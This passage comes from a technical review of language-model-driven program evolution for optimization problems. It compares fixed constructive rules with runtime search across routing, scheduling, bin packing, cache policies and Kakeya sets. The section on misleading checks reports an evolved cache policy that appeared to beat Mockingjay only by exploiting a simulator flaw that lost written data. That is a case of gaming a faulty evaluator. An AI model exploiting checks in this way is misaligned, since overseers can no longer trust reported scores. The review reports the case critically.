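| Vehicle routing | 17.42% | 12.68% | 10.38% | 8.79% |
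| Job-shop scheduling | 28.08% | 11.71% | 17.47% | 18.95% |
| Independent set | 11.35% | 15.33% | 8.31% | 4.20% |

Writing the whole solver beat the constructive template on every problem, although EoH's improvement on facility location was too small, given the variation between runs, to mean much. The three setups came out in the same order on all four problems when tested with ReEvo.

A fixed template also hurt A2DEPT, raising its gap from 8.79% to 16.15% on vehicle routing and from 18.95% to 26.30% on scheduling. When the model could still write whole solvers but the system chose parents at random, the gaps rose only to 10.32% and 20.02%. On vehicle routing, the fixed template therefore raised the gap almost five times as much as random parent choice did. The system still returned its best program, so choosing parents at random removed only part of the selection.

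Even with the same loop and selection method, the benefit of this freedom depended heavily on which language model proposed the programs. With DeepSeek in its reasoning mode, A2DEPT's gap on scheduling was 13.6 percentage points smaller than that of the best rival using a constructive template. With the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, its lead was only 0.6 points. On independent sets, A2DEPT led by 4.9 points with DeepSeek but trailed by 0.3 with Gemini.

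### When people supply the search

On scheduling, a local search that people supplied beat the ones that models wrote. The best result was 10.76%, from MCTS-AHD, which explores possible rewrites as a tree. The supplied search is a template that moves operations between machines and keeps only changes that shorten the schedule. The evolved code guides which moves to try.

To find out how much the guidance mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced it with random numbers. The score, where higher is better, fell from 0.873 to 0.808 on scheduling and from 0.621 to 0.302 on facility location. They conclude that the expert-designed moves account for most of the performance on scheduling. But random guidance lowered the score even less on vehicle routing (0.845 to 0.830) and independent sets (0.844 to 0.818), where the supplied search did not win. For the supplied search to win, its moves must also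 be better than those the model can write itself.

The supplied search's advantage may disappear with more model calls. After 1,000 calls, A2DEPT's gap on scheduling was 9.95%, slightly smaller than the supplied search's gap after 500.

On independent sets, EoH and ReEvo both did worse with the supplied local search than with a constructive template. The search forces a few vertices into the set, removes their neighbors, and then adds vertices until no more fit. The search is simple, and a good constructive rule can beat it.

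### From a greedy rule to a local search

Chen and colleagues traced the ancestry of their best independent-set solver:

| Program | Score | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.38 | A greedy rule that keeps adding the vertex with the fewest neighbors |
| 19 | 25.06 | A combination of ideas from two earlier programs |
| 70 | 25.94 | An iterated local search |
| 318 | 26.44 | Faster data structures and better choices |

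An iterated local search improves an answer until it gets stuck, disturbs it, and then improves it again. Program 70 had the disturbance step, several kinds of small change, and the code that coordinates them. It appeared in the fourth generation, without a series of half-finished searches that each had to survive selection.

Selection almost ended this line of programs before the search appeared. The main selection step rejected program 19 because its score had not improved enough. A second step, which samples from all earlier programs, brought it back.

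The language model and its prompts both contributed to the result. The prompt for rewriting the main routine includes a request for a "totally new strategy" to escape local optima. Another prompt gives local search operators as an example of the parts that later edits may change. Selection could keep the search only after the model had written it. The step to program 70 accounts for 43% of the improvement from program 2 to program 318, so other changes account for more than half.

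This is a single line of descent, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many other drafts used search. The instances used to measure fitness were ordinary random graphs with 50 to 500 vertices, chosen to cover a range of sizes and not for difficulty. The example shows that evolution can turn a greedy rule into a search, but it doesn't connect the search to hard instances.

Whole solvers also have more parts that must be consistent with each other. In programs 158 and 160, the model stored each set of vertices as a single number to speed up the search, but it updated only some of the functions that used the old format, so the programs crashed. Updating all of them could have made the search faster.

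### More time and new distributions

Chen and colleagues also varied the time limit on vehicle routing from 30 to 300 seconds. A2DEPT's normalized score rose from 0.905 to 0.925 and EoH's from 0.792 to 0.823, so A2DEPT's lead shrank slightly. If its open-ended programs had won mainly by using extra time to search, the lead would probably have grown. However, the paper's text gives these limits for the whole set of instances, while the caption gives them for each instance. If the caption is right, even 30 seconds may have been long enough for most of the improvement.

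The second test used vehicle routing with delivery times, where customers may be clustered, randomly scattered or a mixture. One solver evolved on each layout and then faced all three:

| Evolved on | Clustered | Random | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustered | 23.05% | 32.52% | 28.77% |
| Random | 24.37% | 28.40% | 26.07% |
| Mixed | 25.87% | 31.07% | 28.50% |

No solver failed badly on a new layout, and the solver evolved on random layouts did better on mixed layouts than the one evolved on mixed layouts. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the solvers learned general strategies. Finding out whether search contributed to these results would require comparing the solvers with fixed rules.

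Two confounds affect all of these comparisons. First, a searching program may use more of its allowed time. A constructive rule that finishes early could run again with random variations and keep the best answer, but nobody measured how much of the gap this would close. Second, whole solvers differ from template-bound ones in more than search. They can use better data structures, combine rules or calculate useful quantities in advance. Evolving them also uses more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On vehicle routing, EoH used about four times as many tokens when it moved from the constructive template to whole solvers.

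### The code writer's bias

Programmers may favor explicit search because it is short to write. To find the best split of a list of numbers, a program can try them all, which takes a few lines and no insight into the problem. Nobody knows a fast rule that always does as well. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so a short, slow program is often a sensible choice. Language models learn from code that people wrote and may have picked up the same habit. If so, searches would appear in evolved programs even on easy instances, without selection favoring them.

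This argument explains brute force better than the winning searches. A list of 60 numbers has about 6 × 10¹⁷ splits, far too many for brute force to try within a normal time limit. Program 70 is also much more elaborate than the greedy rule it descends from. A preference for short code may lead a model to try a search, but it does not explain why the model would write a complicated one that works well. Library calls are an exception, because one line can start a sophisticated optimizer.

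The evidence that models also tend to write searches is mixed. In the kissing problem they often listed positions directly, and the best independent-set solver evolved from a greedy rule. AlphaEvolve did better in search mode, which would be surprising if the model wrote equally good searches without being asked.

An agent may also search before it submits a program. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let agents run their own experiments between official evaluations. On online bin packing, one agent generated 400 lists of items and measured where Best Fit wasted space. It then wrote a placement rule with 13 adjustable values and tuned them on those lists. On the hidden instances, the submitted rule used 5.39% more bins than a lower bound, compared with 6.55% for Best Fit. The finished program places each item by a fixed rule, so counting the candidates it considers at runtime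 would leave out the search that produced it.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments kept the proposer and prompt fixed while varying the difficulty of the instances and counting how many programs searched. Peng and colleagues offer a good model for such a test, with a control condition that removes only the agents' ability to run experiments. On bin packing with DeepSeek, removing this ability raised the average excess from 3.42% to 5.54%.

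Random 3-SAT would suit the missing experiment because researchers can vary its difficulty without changing the prompt or the number of variables. One group of runs could use formulas with 3 clauses per variable, which simple rules usually solve, and another could use formulas with about 4.1. Within each group, half of the runs would allow one second per formula and half would allow 100 seconds. Programs would read the time limit as an input, so the prompt could stay the same. The model would write the whole solver, starting from a program that neither searches nor follows a useful rule. Scores would include partial credit for satisfied clauses.

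Researchers would then run every program on the same test formulas and count the candidates it generates. They would need to count first drafts separately, because later drafts build on programs that selection has already favored. Runs with random scores would show how much the population changes when selection doesn't depend on performance.

These invented figures for the share of programs that search show how the results might separate the explanations:

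| Explanation | First drafts | Survivors on easy formulas | Survivors on hard formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proposer writes searches anyway | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Selection favors search everywhere | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Selection favors search on hard instances | 20% | 20% | 70% |

If hard instances favor search because search can use extra time, the increase in the last row should be larger with a limit of 100 seconds than with 1 second. If the longer limit also produces an increase on easy formulas, that would suggest the cause is the time limit rather than difficulty. Asking for search in the prompt in some runs would also measure the prompt's effect.

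The experiment would be affordable. Researchers would need about 15 runs in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions if the final program searched in 20% of runs in one and 70% in the other. In one of their comparisons, Chen and colleagues limited each run to about $1.40 of model calls. At that price, the 60 main runs would cost about $84, plus the cost of computing time and the runs with random scores.

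## When fixed constructive rules win

A program that builds one answer by a fixed rule may score as well as a search, or better, under five conditions:

1. The program must decide immediately and cannot revise its decisions.
2. Running time counts in the score.
3. The best answer has a short description.
4. The instances are so simple that a rule already comes close to the best possible answer.
5. The program cannot check its candidates, or checks them with a misleading model.

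### Irreversible decisions

Google's data centers use a system called Borg to assign incoming jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. A machine with no free memory can't take another job, even if half of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks the machines able to run a job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

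−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to the least when c equals m, so the function favors machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. For a job that needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, it gives these scores:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |
| 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
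| 16 cores, 10 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.56 |

Placing the job on the last machine would leave 12 cores with only 2 GB of memory, so few later jobs could use them. A search would have trouble improving on this ranking, because the value of a placement depends on jobs that have not arrived yet.

Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the scoring rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. They also valued readable code because engineers can understand it, debug it, predict its behavior and deploy it easily. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine unable to run it. Only the scoring function could evolve, within a template supplied by Borg. The result is evidence that a fixed rule can be valuable here, but the rule did not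 have to compete with a search.

Processor caches leave even less time for each decision. A cache is a small, fast memory for data that the processor may need again. When it is full, a replacement policy chooses which block of data to remove. The standard policy, LRU, removes the block that has gone unused the longest. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve new policies in a simulator. The prompt specified code that engineers could build in hardware, with at most 48 KB of stored state, and longer programs lost points. The language models did not always follow these instructions, so people also checked the final candidates by hand.

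The runs started from Mockingjay, the best earlier policy. Mockingjay predicts when the processor will next need each block and removes the one with the latest predicted use. After 18 days, AlphaEvolve had a policy that let the processor complete 8.0% more instructions per cycle than LRU on a standard set of programs, compared with 7.0% for Mockingjay. One addition is a two-bit counter for each block, which makes frequently used blocks less likely to be removed.

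Performance still improved by another 1.5% when Gupta and colleagues had AlphaEvolve tune 13 of the policy's constants separately for each program. This search took up to eight days and ran outside the processor, while the policy itself still followed a fixed rule. They measured the gain on the same programs they had tuned for, so it shows that specialization helps but not that the tuned constants would help on other programs.

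A fixed rule can also adapt to an instance while it runs, without comparing complete answers. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) gives an example from cloud computing, where providers sell spare machines at discounts of 60% to 90% but can take them back at any time. The task is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible, and each move to another machine takes setup time. The best published policy compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and, if the job is behind, uses any discounted machine available. This policy can lose a lot of time moving between machines that providers soon take back.

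The evolved policy records how often discounted machines have recently been available and how long they have lasted. If the supply is unstable and the deadline allows, it waits. This raised the average savings by 7%, and by up to 16.7% on individual test cases. The final tests included the cases used for selection, so some of the gain may come from fitting those cases. The policy adapts to each instance without comparing alternative schedules, so a program doesn't have to search to adapt.

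### Running time in the score

Some large language models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Busy experts can overload their processors, so operators run a program that copies those experts and redistributes all the experts among the processors. *Barbarians at the Gate* used OpenEvolve to evolve such a program, with a score that gave equal weight to load balance and the program's running time.

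They started from an open-source program by the AI company DeepSeek. It sorts the experts by load and puts each one on the least-loaded processor with room. They also compared the results with an unpublished program from a leading AI lab. All three programs achieved a balance of 0.66, which is the average load divided by the largest load, but their running times were very different:

| Program | Running time |
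| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's greedy program | 540 ms |
| The AI lab's program | 19.6 ms |
| Evolved program | 3.7 ms |

In *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues describe the evolved program's main idea as a zigzag. The program takes the experts from heaviest load to lightest and deals them out to the processors in order, then in reverse order, and so on. With two processors and four experts whose loads are 9, 8, 5 and 4, the first processor gets the 9 and the 4, and the second gets the 8 and the 5, for a total of 13 each.

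The zigzag uses only each expert's place in the sorted list, so it can do worse than the greedy rule. Suppose six experts have loads of 10, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and two processors have room for three each. The zigzag gives totals of 14 and 6, while the greedy rule gives 13 and 7. On the researchers' test data, this weakness did not affect the overall balance.

The evolved program replaced a greedy loop with a fixed zigzag pattern. Neither program searches, because each builds only one assignment. The greedy program compares processors at each step, whereas the zigzag calculates every expert's position directly. Much of the speedup also came from replacing slow Python loops with operations on whole arrays. The AI lab's program already used a zigzag, so the last fivefold speedup must have come from other changes. The case is evidence that penalizing running time favors programs that make fewer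 comparisons, but it does not compare a fixed rule with a search.

The zigzag did not help at first, and early versions sometimes made the balance worse. The large gains came when the program used it at several stages. Like a search, a fixed pattern may need several changes before it improves the score.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with newer language models, reports a program 13 times as fast as the AI lab's. One evolved solution used Hamilton's method, a way to divide seats in a legislature, to decide how many copies each expert should have. The method gives each party the whole-number part of its proportional share, then gives the remaining seats to the parties with the largest fractions left over. For evenly spread workloads, this avoids a slow search over the numbers of copies, so it comes closer to a rule replacing a search.

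*Barbarians at the Gate* gives an exact scoring formula for another task, which is to rearrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. If h is the share of text the model can reuse and t is the running time, the score is

0.5h + 0.5/(1 + t).

If t is in seconds, a program that takes almost no time gets 0.5 from the second term, and one that takes a second gets 0.25. A search lasting one second would have to raise h by 50 percentage points to match an instant rule, and one lasting a tenth of a second would have to raise it by about 9 points. Under this score, the evolved program reached about the same h as the original and ran three times as fast. It split the table into groups less often and used a simple rule to order each row.

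Running time can also matter because people are waiting for the result. To train its Gemini models, Google divides large matrix multiplications into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Engineers can search for a good size by timing many options, but they have to repeat the search whenever the shapes change. AlphaEvolve instead evolved a rule that chooses the tile size for any shape. Novikov and colleagues report that this made the operation 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. They compared the rule with one written by experts, which doesn't measure how much speed it loses relative to a full search for each shape.

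### Answers with a short description

Sometimes the best answer is so structured that a short program can build it. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, for example, has the most edges of any 50-vertex graph without triangles or cycles of length four, and it has a short description in code. A local search that changes one edge at a time can get stuck at many irregular graphs. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that few of those graphs correspond to simple programs, so a search over programs may avoid them.

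A constructive rule has a larger advantage when the task covers infinitely many sizes. In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, a program receives a size n and must build an answer for it. The evaluator averages the program's results over many values of n. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for Kakeya sets with as few points as possible. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction.

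In the finite-field version of the problem, the coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and arithmetic is modulo p. With p = 3, the plane has nine points, and lines can run in four directions. The smallest Kakeya set there has seven points.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. That is 53 of the 125 points when p = 5, and 697 of the 2,197 points when p = 13. The program builds the set directly from the squares modulo p, without comparing alternative sets.

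There are infinitely many such primes, so searching one size at a time could never establish this result. A search at p = 13 could at best find a small set for that prime, and a mathematician would still have to find a pattern that works for the others. The search would also get much harder as p grew, because there are 2^(p³) possible sets.

The improvement in size was small, because AlphaEvolve's construction had the same first two terms as the best earlier one and reduced only the remainder. But mathematicians can prove theorems about an explicit construction. Google's reasoning system Deep Think derived the formula and proved it, and another system, AlphaProof, converted the proof into a form a computer could check. AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions, where Georgiev and colleagues checked the proofs by hand.

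They found that programs generalized better when AlphaEvolve had less data. When they wanted a formula, they showed AlphaEvolve the best previous answers only for small n. They think this encourages more fundamental ideas, perhaps because a program has fewer individual answers to imitate. They do not compare scores with and without this restriction, so this is practical advice rather than a measured effect.

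Scoring a program on many sizes does not guarantee that it will be a pure formula. When AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction for Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets, it also added small tricks that happened to help with small primes. Most of the programs for spreading electrons over a sphere also included a short search.

### Simple instances

Searching can improve the result only slightly when a fast rule already gives an answer close to the best possible one. This can happen in online bin packing when the lists are very long. Although the items arrive in random order, lists of thousands of items all contain nearly the same mix of sizes, so a rule that suits the distribution suits almost every list.

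On new lists of 10,000 items from its own distribution, FSW, the FunSearch rule for mostly medium-sized items, used 0.37% more bins than a lower bound on the number needed. Even a search given every item in advance could not reduce the number of bins by more than that.

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that the instances used in this line of research are relatively simple. Their two-threshold version of FunSearch's rule for item sizes between 20 and 100 used the same number of bins as the original on 68.8% of 1,000 lists and differed by one bin on the rest.

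FSW was harder to simplify because its score for each bin depends partly on the score of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez therefore studied the rule's behavior instead of its formula. They ran it alongside Worst Fit, which puts each item in the emptiest open bin, and compared their decisions on 50,000 items. FSW usually chose the same bin or opened a new one. It tended to open a new bin when Worst Fit's choice would have left less than about 20 units free.

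They summarized its behavior in three steps:

- If the item exactly fills an open bin, put it there.
- Otherwise, use the emptiest bin that would still have more than about 20 units free.
- If there is no such bin, open a new one.

Like FunSearch's other rule, FSW therefore avoids leaving gaps too small for most later items.

The simple rule that Herrmann and Pallez built from this description did 0.12% better than FSW and 0.15% better than a rule that EoH had evolved for the same distribution. Several other choices of thresholds worked almost as well. Three quite different programs performed almost equally well, so there was probably little left to gain on these instances.

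The threshold of about 20 does not appear in FSW's code, so Herrmann and Pallez could find it only by experiment. A short rule can therefore be hard to understand, which weakens one of the practical reasons for choosing rules over searches.

On lists of small items, their simple rule can use up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the capacity and b is the larger threshold. With c = 100 and b = 21, that is 27% too many. Best Fit has no such thresholds, and it came first across the 12 varied datasets that Sim and colleagues tested.

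### Misleading checks

When a program can only estimate the quality of its candidates, a large search tends to pick candidates it has overestimated. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the program's estimates add an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The candidate with the best estimate out of 1,000 will look about 10.2 units better than the average candidate, but its true quality will be only about 1.0 unit better. With a million candidates, the true advantage rises only to about 1.5. A fixed rule whose answers are typically 2 units better than the average candidate would beat both searches.

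More searching still helps a little in this example because the errors are random. If the model consistently overrates a certain kind of bad answer, a longer search can give a worse result.

Cache policies show how much a misleading model can cost. Mockingjay predicts when the processor will need data again from the instruction that requested it. This works well on the standard programs, but not on recordings of the workloads on Google's servers. A single copying routine, for example, may handle both small pieces of data that the program soon reuses and large ones that it never needs again. An average prediction suits neither. Gupta and colleagues measured these changes in performance relative to LRU, on a simulated processor that also fetches some data in advance:

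| Policy | Change from LRU |
| --- | --- |
| Mockingjay | −9.5% |
| SHiP, an older policy | +2.9% |
| Evolved policy that gives Mockingjay's predictor more context | +5.4% |
| Evolved policy without Mockingjay's predictions of reuse times | +8.2% |

The best policy keeps a simpler record of whether each instruction's requests tend to find their data in the cache. It updates the record at every access, so it learns faster than SHiP, which waits until a block leaves the cache. The policy took two days to evolve. Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that comparable work had previously taken people months.

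The table shows that a program can lose to a very simple rule when the program's predictions are wrong. It does not compare rules with searches, because Mockingjay is a fixed rule, but a runtime search that relied on the same predictions would also be affected by their errors. Gupta and colleagues used the same 11 workloads for selection and the final measurements, although the final runs were longer, so these figures provide little evidence about transfer.

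A program that doesn't search at runtime can still exploit a faulty check, because the evolution loop that produced it is also a search. One evolved cache policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% on the standard programs. It did so by skipping the cache when the processor wrote data, which the simulator then lost. The simulator's code included a check for this, but the compiler had removed it to make the simulator faster.

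### The compute-cost objection

Even when a program can check its candidates perfectly, every candidate it tries uses time and memory that a better direct rule could have used. Brute-force code is short, but this gives it little advantage when selection rewards performance within a fixed amount of computing.

The objection comes from discussions of neural networks, which usually do a fixed amount of computing for each output. Any computing a network uses to compare alternatives is unavailable for calculating a good answer directly, so training might favor a large collection of rules of thumb over an explicit search.

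Evolved programs, however, often have runtime left over that a constructive rule may be unable to use. If a rule takes a millisecond and the limit is also a millisecond, a program can make time for search only by simplifying the rule. If the limit is 100 seconds, the rule uses a hundred-thousandth of it, and the program can search for the rest of the time without simplifying the rule. The objection then applies only if a better rule could use those 100 seconds.

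A constructive rule could spend a long time analyzing an instance before it starts to build an answer. But the evolved constructive rules that Wu and colleagues tested on the traveling salesman problem left most of their two minutes unused and did much worse than guided local search. The objection about compute time is therefore strong for processor caches and for scores that penalize each millisecond, but weak for evaluators that allow seconds or minutes that would otherwise go unused.

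*Barbarians at the Gate* comes closest to testing this on a single problem. The task is to order database transactions, which have to wait for each other when they use the same data. A good order reduces the total time to complete them.

In the online version, the scheduling program's running time could grow only linearly with the number of transactions. The program did not know in advance what each transaction would read or write, and it could not change the order later. The best program OpenEvolve found was a published greedy rule, Shortest Makespan First. At each step, it takes a small random sample of the remaining transactions and adds the one that increases the total time least. Some evolved programs compared all the remaining transactions at each step, which broke the running-time limit. The language models had probably seen the published rule in training, so its rediscovery is weak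 evidence that selection favors rules.

In the offline version, the program knew every transaction and had no such limits. The best program searched at runtime and reduced total time by 34% compared with the greedy rule, although the paper's summary of results says 20%. In their follow-up, Cheng and colleagues report a 60% improvement over the greedy rule.

The same kind of evolution loop therefore produced a rule under tight restrictions and a search when they were lifted, as the objection about computing time would predict. But the offline version removed three restrictions at once, so the extra computing time may not be the main cause. Knowing what each transaction will do also lets a program check a schedule accurately before using it.

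### Rules as starting points

The offline scheduling program is a hybrid, in which a constructive rule supplies the starting point for a search. The printed code works in four stages:

1. Sort the transactions by their number of writes, then by length.
2. Take out each transaction in turn, try it in every position and keep the best one. Repeat until a full pass brings no improvement.
3. Swap random pairs of transactions and keep the swaps that reduce the total time.
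4. Score some completely random orders and use one if it is better.

The researchers used lists of 500 transactions. A single pass of the second stage tests 250,000 schedules, whereas the greedy rule makes about 4,000 comparisons in total if it samples eight transactions at each step. With the code's default settings, the third stage tries only 500 of the 124,750 possible swaps, and the last stage scores ten random orders without trying to improve them. So most of the gain probably comes from the sorted start and the second stage, although the researchers did not measure each stage separately.

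During evolution, programs that started from a random order and only swapped pairs of transactions soon got stuck. Swapping became useful once programs combined it with a greedy construction. The sorted order already avoids many conflicts, and moving a transaction to any position can fix problems that swaps miss.

How long a hybrid should search depends on how the evaluator treats time. Under the score for rearranging tables, it would usually do best to return the rule's answer without searching further, because even a tenth of a second of search has to raise the reuse rate by about nine percentage points to offset the time penalty. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, it should search for the full 100 seconds, because the evaluator doesn't penalize time within that limit.

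## What follows for program search on broad tasks

Program evolution usually targets one problem at a time. In a broader task, the same program must handle more variation. The task may include more kinds of instance, such as lists of items that arrive in random, rising or falling order of size, or several related problems, such as delivery routes with and without time windows. The objective may also vary, for example from total distance in one case to finishing time in another.

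Any of these changes can make a good rule perform badly. *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two old rules for planning delivery routes. One always drives to the nearest customer. The other, the savings rule, drives to the customer where going directly, rather than by way of the depot, saves the most distance. On instances with 100 customers, the savings rule's routes averaged 19.80 in total length, compared with 20.85 for the nearest-customer rule. When vehicles no longer had to return to the depot, the savings rule did worse, averaging 15.88 compared with 13.68, because avoiding a return trip saves no distance when vehicles don't make one.

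A local search adapts more easily to a new objective because the code that compares candidates is separate from the code that produces them. Changing one line of the swapping program for number partitioning could make it minimize a different quantity.

### What each kind of program costs

Three kinds of program could win as a task gets broader:

| Program | To find | To store | To run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
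| One simple rule | One evolution run | A few lines | Milliseconds |
| Portfolio of specialized rules | A run for each rule, or one run that selects a whole set, plus a way to choose | Every rule and the code that chooses | One rule and the choice, or every rule |
| General search with problem-specific guidance | One search method, plus guidance for each problem | One program and its guidance | As much time as the evaluator allows |

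Storing the rules is rarely a problem, since a thousand rules of 30 lines each take up only 30,000 lines. Finding them can take a lot of computation. Four optional constraints give 16 different routing problems, and 20 give more than a million, which is far too many to evolve a rule for each.

A general search avoids this if one method suits all the problems. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give Go, chess and shogi as examples in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. Tree search plays all three well with guidance learned for each game, but people wrote that tree search. The toy model predicts that search helps when there are many types of instance, but it assumes that one search works on all of them. AlphaEvolve's Ramsey programs, by contrast, did not seem to work outside their own cases. A single simple rule can also do well on a broad test, as Best Fit did across 12 packing datasets.

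### Rules that complement each other

Selection on average score tends to discard specialists. Suppose three rules have these gaps on four instances:

| Rule | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

C has the best average, but a program that runs both A and B and keeps the better answer has a gap of only 2%. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds this into selection by scoring a whole set of rules together. It takes the best result in the set on each instance and averages those results.

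Returns provably diminish as the set grows. Adding B to A lowers the average gap by 4 points, from 6% to 2%, but adding B to A and C together lowers it by only 1.5 points, from 3.5% to 2%. The system builds its set greedily, starting with the rule that has the best average and then adding whichever rule helps most. In the example it would start with C, so its best set of two would have a gap of 3.5%, compared with 2% for A and B. A greedy set of ten rules is guaranteed at least 59% of the largest improvement over the best single rule that any ten rules in the pool could give.

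Liu and colleagues gave their system and three older ones 2,000 program evaluations per run. All the programs were constructive rules. The table compares average gaps for the best single rule from an older system, the best set of ten from an older system, and ten rules from EoH-S:

| Test | One rule | Ten rules with the best averages | Ten complementary rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traveling salesman, 100 cities | 14.9% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
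| Traveling salesman, 500 cities | 18.5% | 15.7% | 11.1% |
| Traveling salesman, TSPLib benchmark | 18.4% | 16.5% | 9.3% |
| Vehicle routing, the X family | 27.0% | 22.4% | 19.6% |

The paper reports a 50–60% improvement over the next-best method on the traveling salesman tests, but its figures for 50 to 500 cities give 27–49%. That is still a large gain, and most of it seems to come from selecting rules that complement each other. On the bin-packing training instances, ten rules chosen this way had an average gap of 3.26%. When the system instead kept the rules with the best averages, the gap was 3.73%, about the same as for the ten best rules from ReEvo.

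The scores assume that the program runs all ten constructive rules on every instance and compares the answers, which is a small runtime search. No program could do this in online bin packing, because placements are final, so the bin-packing gaps assume a choice that is possible only in hindsight.

### One rule for each kind of instance

A portfolio doesn't have to run every rule if it has a way to pick a suitable one in advance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, tried this with InstSpecHH, which divides bin packing into 4,500 kinds of instance by number of items, distribution of item sizes, arrival order, bin capacity, and average item size relative to capacity. It divides vehicle routing into 675 kinds in a similar way.

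For 70% of the kinds, the system evolved a separate rule with up to 800 calls to a language model. It then tried the rules from the 20 most similar kinds and kept whichever did best. The remaining 30% tested whether the portfolio worked on new combinations of features. The gaps below are for those unseen kinds:

| Rule used | Bin packing | Vehicle routing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rule from EoH for everything | 10.84% | 5.36% |
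| Random choice among the rules for the nearest kinds | 4.95% | 4.69% |
| Rule for the nearest kind | 4.88% | 4.40% |
| Language model chooses among the nearest | 4.78% | 4.38% |
| Small neural network chooses among the nearest | 4.62% | 4.39% |

On bin packing, choosing at random among nearby rules gave about 95% of the best chooser's improvement, so the method of choosing hardly mattered once the system had narrowed the options to similar kinds.

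Borrowing rules mattered much more. Without borrowing, the gap on unseen kinds of instance rose to 7.03% for bin packing and 8.89% for routing, which is worse than using one rule for everything. The rule that evolved for a kind of instance was often not the best available rule for it, so the separate runs produced useful variety more reliably than good specialists.

The portfolio may also be much larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 16.61% over Best Fit on lists sorted from smallest item to largest. These make up a third of the kinds of list, so they account for about nine tenths of the average gain of roughly 6 points. A portfolio of Best Fit and one good rule for such lists might provide most of the benefit. Ke and colleagues co-evolved one such rule, which removed more than two thirds of Best Fit's gap on a benchmark with the smallest items first.

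Producing the 3,150 bin-packing rules required up to 2.5 million model calls, compared with 800 for the single rule. At about 2.8 hours per rule, one machine would take a year to produce them all. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this approach becomes more efficient after about 3,152 instances, but they compare it only with evolving a new rule for every instance. They did not test what a single rule could achieve with 2.5 million calls. The chooser also needs the order and distribution of the items before packing starts, which an online program may not have.

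Both projects measured their routing results against a general search program. The traveling salesman gaps at 50 to 500 cities are relative to LKH, a solver based on the Lin–Kernighan local search, and InstSpecHH's routing gaps are relative to Hybrid Genetic Search, which combines and improves sets of routes. Ten rules were still 6.5% behind LKH at 100 cities, and a portfolio of 472 rules was about 4.4% behind Hybrid Genetic Search. People developed these solvers over many years, and the comparisons did not give rules and solvers equal running time. The results are evidence that one search can cover a wide range of instances, but they do not show whether program evolution would find such a search.

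### Evolving on several problems at once

In an October 2026 study, Xie and colleagues moved from new kinds of instance to new problems. The problems came from two families, vehicle routing and job-shop scheduling, each with four optional constraints. In routing, for example, vehicles may end their route at the last customer, or customers may accept deliveries only at certain times. In each family, the system trained on the four problems with exactly one constraint. It was then tested on new instances of those four problems and on 12 unseen problems, which had either no constraint or several.

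The system, MECo, first evolves a population of programs on each training problem. It then pairs two populations and evolves programs for the combined problem, preferring pairs whose programs already do fairly well on each other's training instances. Because it has no instances of the combined problem, it scores each program by its average result on instances of the separate problems. Finally, it keeps four programs whose strengths cover different combinations and makes no further changes to them.

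The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 2,000 programs per family in each of three runs. These are the average costs on the 12 unseen problems:

| Method | Routing: distance | Scheduling: finishing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rule (nearest customer or earliest completion) | 23.69 | 1,548.6 |
| EoH, evolved on the same four problems | 23.49 | 1,540.1 |
| MoH, the best rival | 22.55 | 1,487.3 |
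| MECo | 22.11 | 1,474.4 |

MECo's routing lead over MoH is about 2%, roughly equal to the variation between runs, so it could be chance. The best evidence comes from a larger scheduling test with ten runs per method. Putting EoH inside the multi-task framework reduced its average finishing time on unseen problems from 1,556 to 1,497, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The portfolio has no method for choosing which program to use. Xie and colleagues ran all four programs on every test problem and reported the one with the best average on that problem. A portfolio of just the two old routing rules, chosen between in hindsight in the same way, would average 22.97, better than four of the eight evolved rivals. The savings rule alone beat MECo's programs on the four routing problems without open routes or time windows.

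Training on several problems mainly saved design effort. When later given training instances for a routing problem with pickups, length limits and time windows, ReEvo lowered its objective value from 35.92 to 33.84 with 500 new programs. MECo reached 33.90 with 500 new programs shared between that problem and another.

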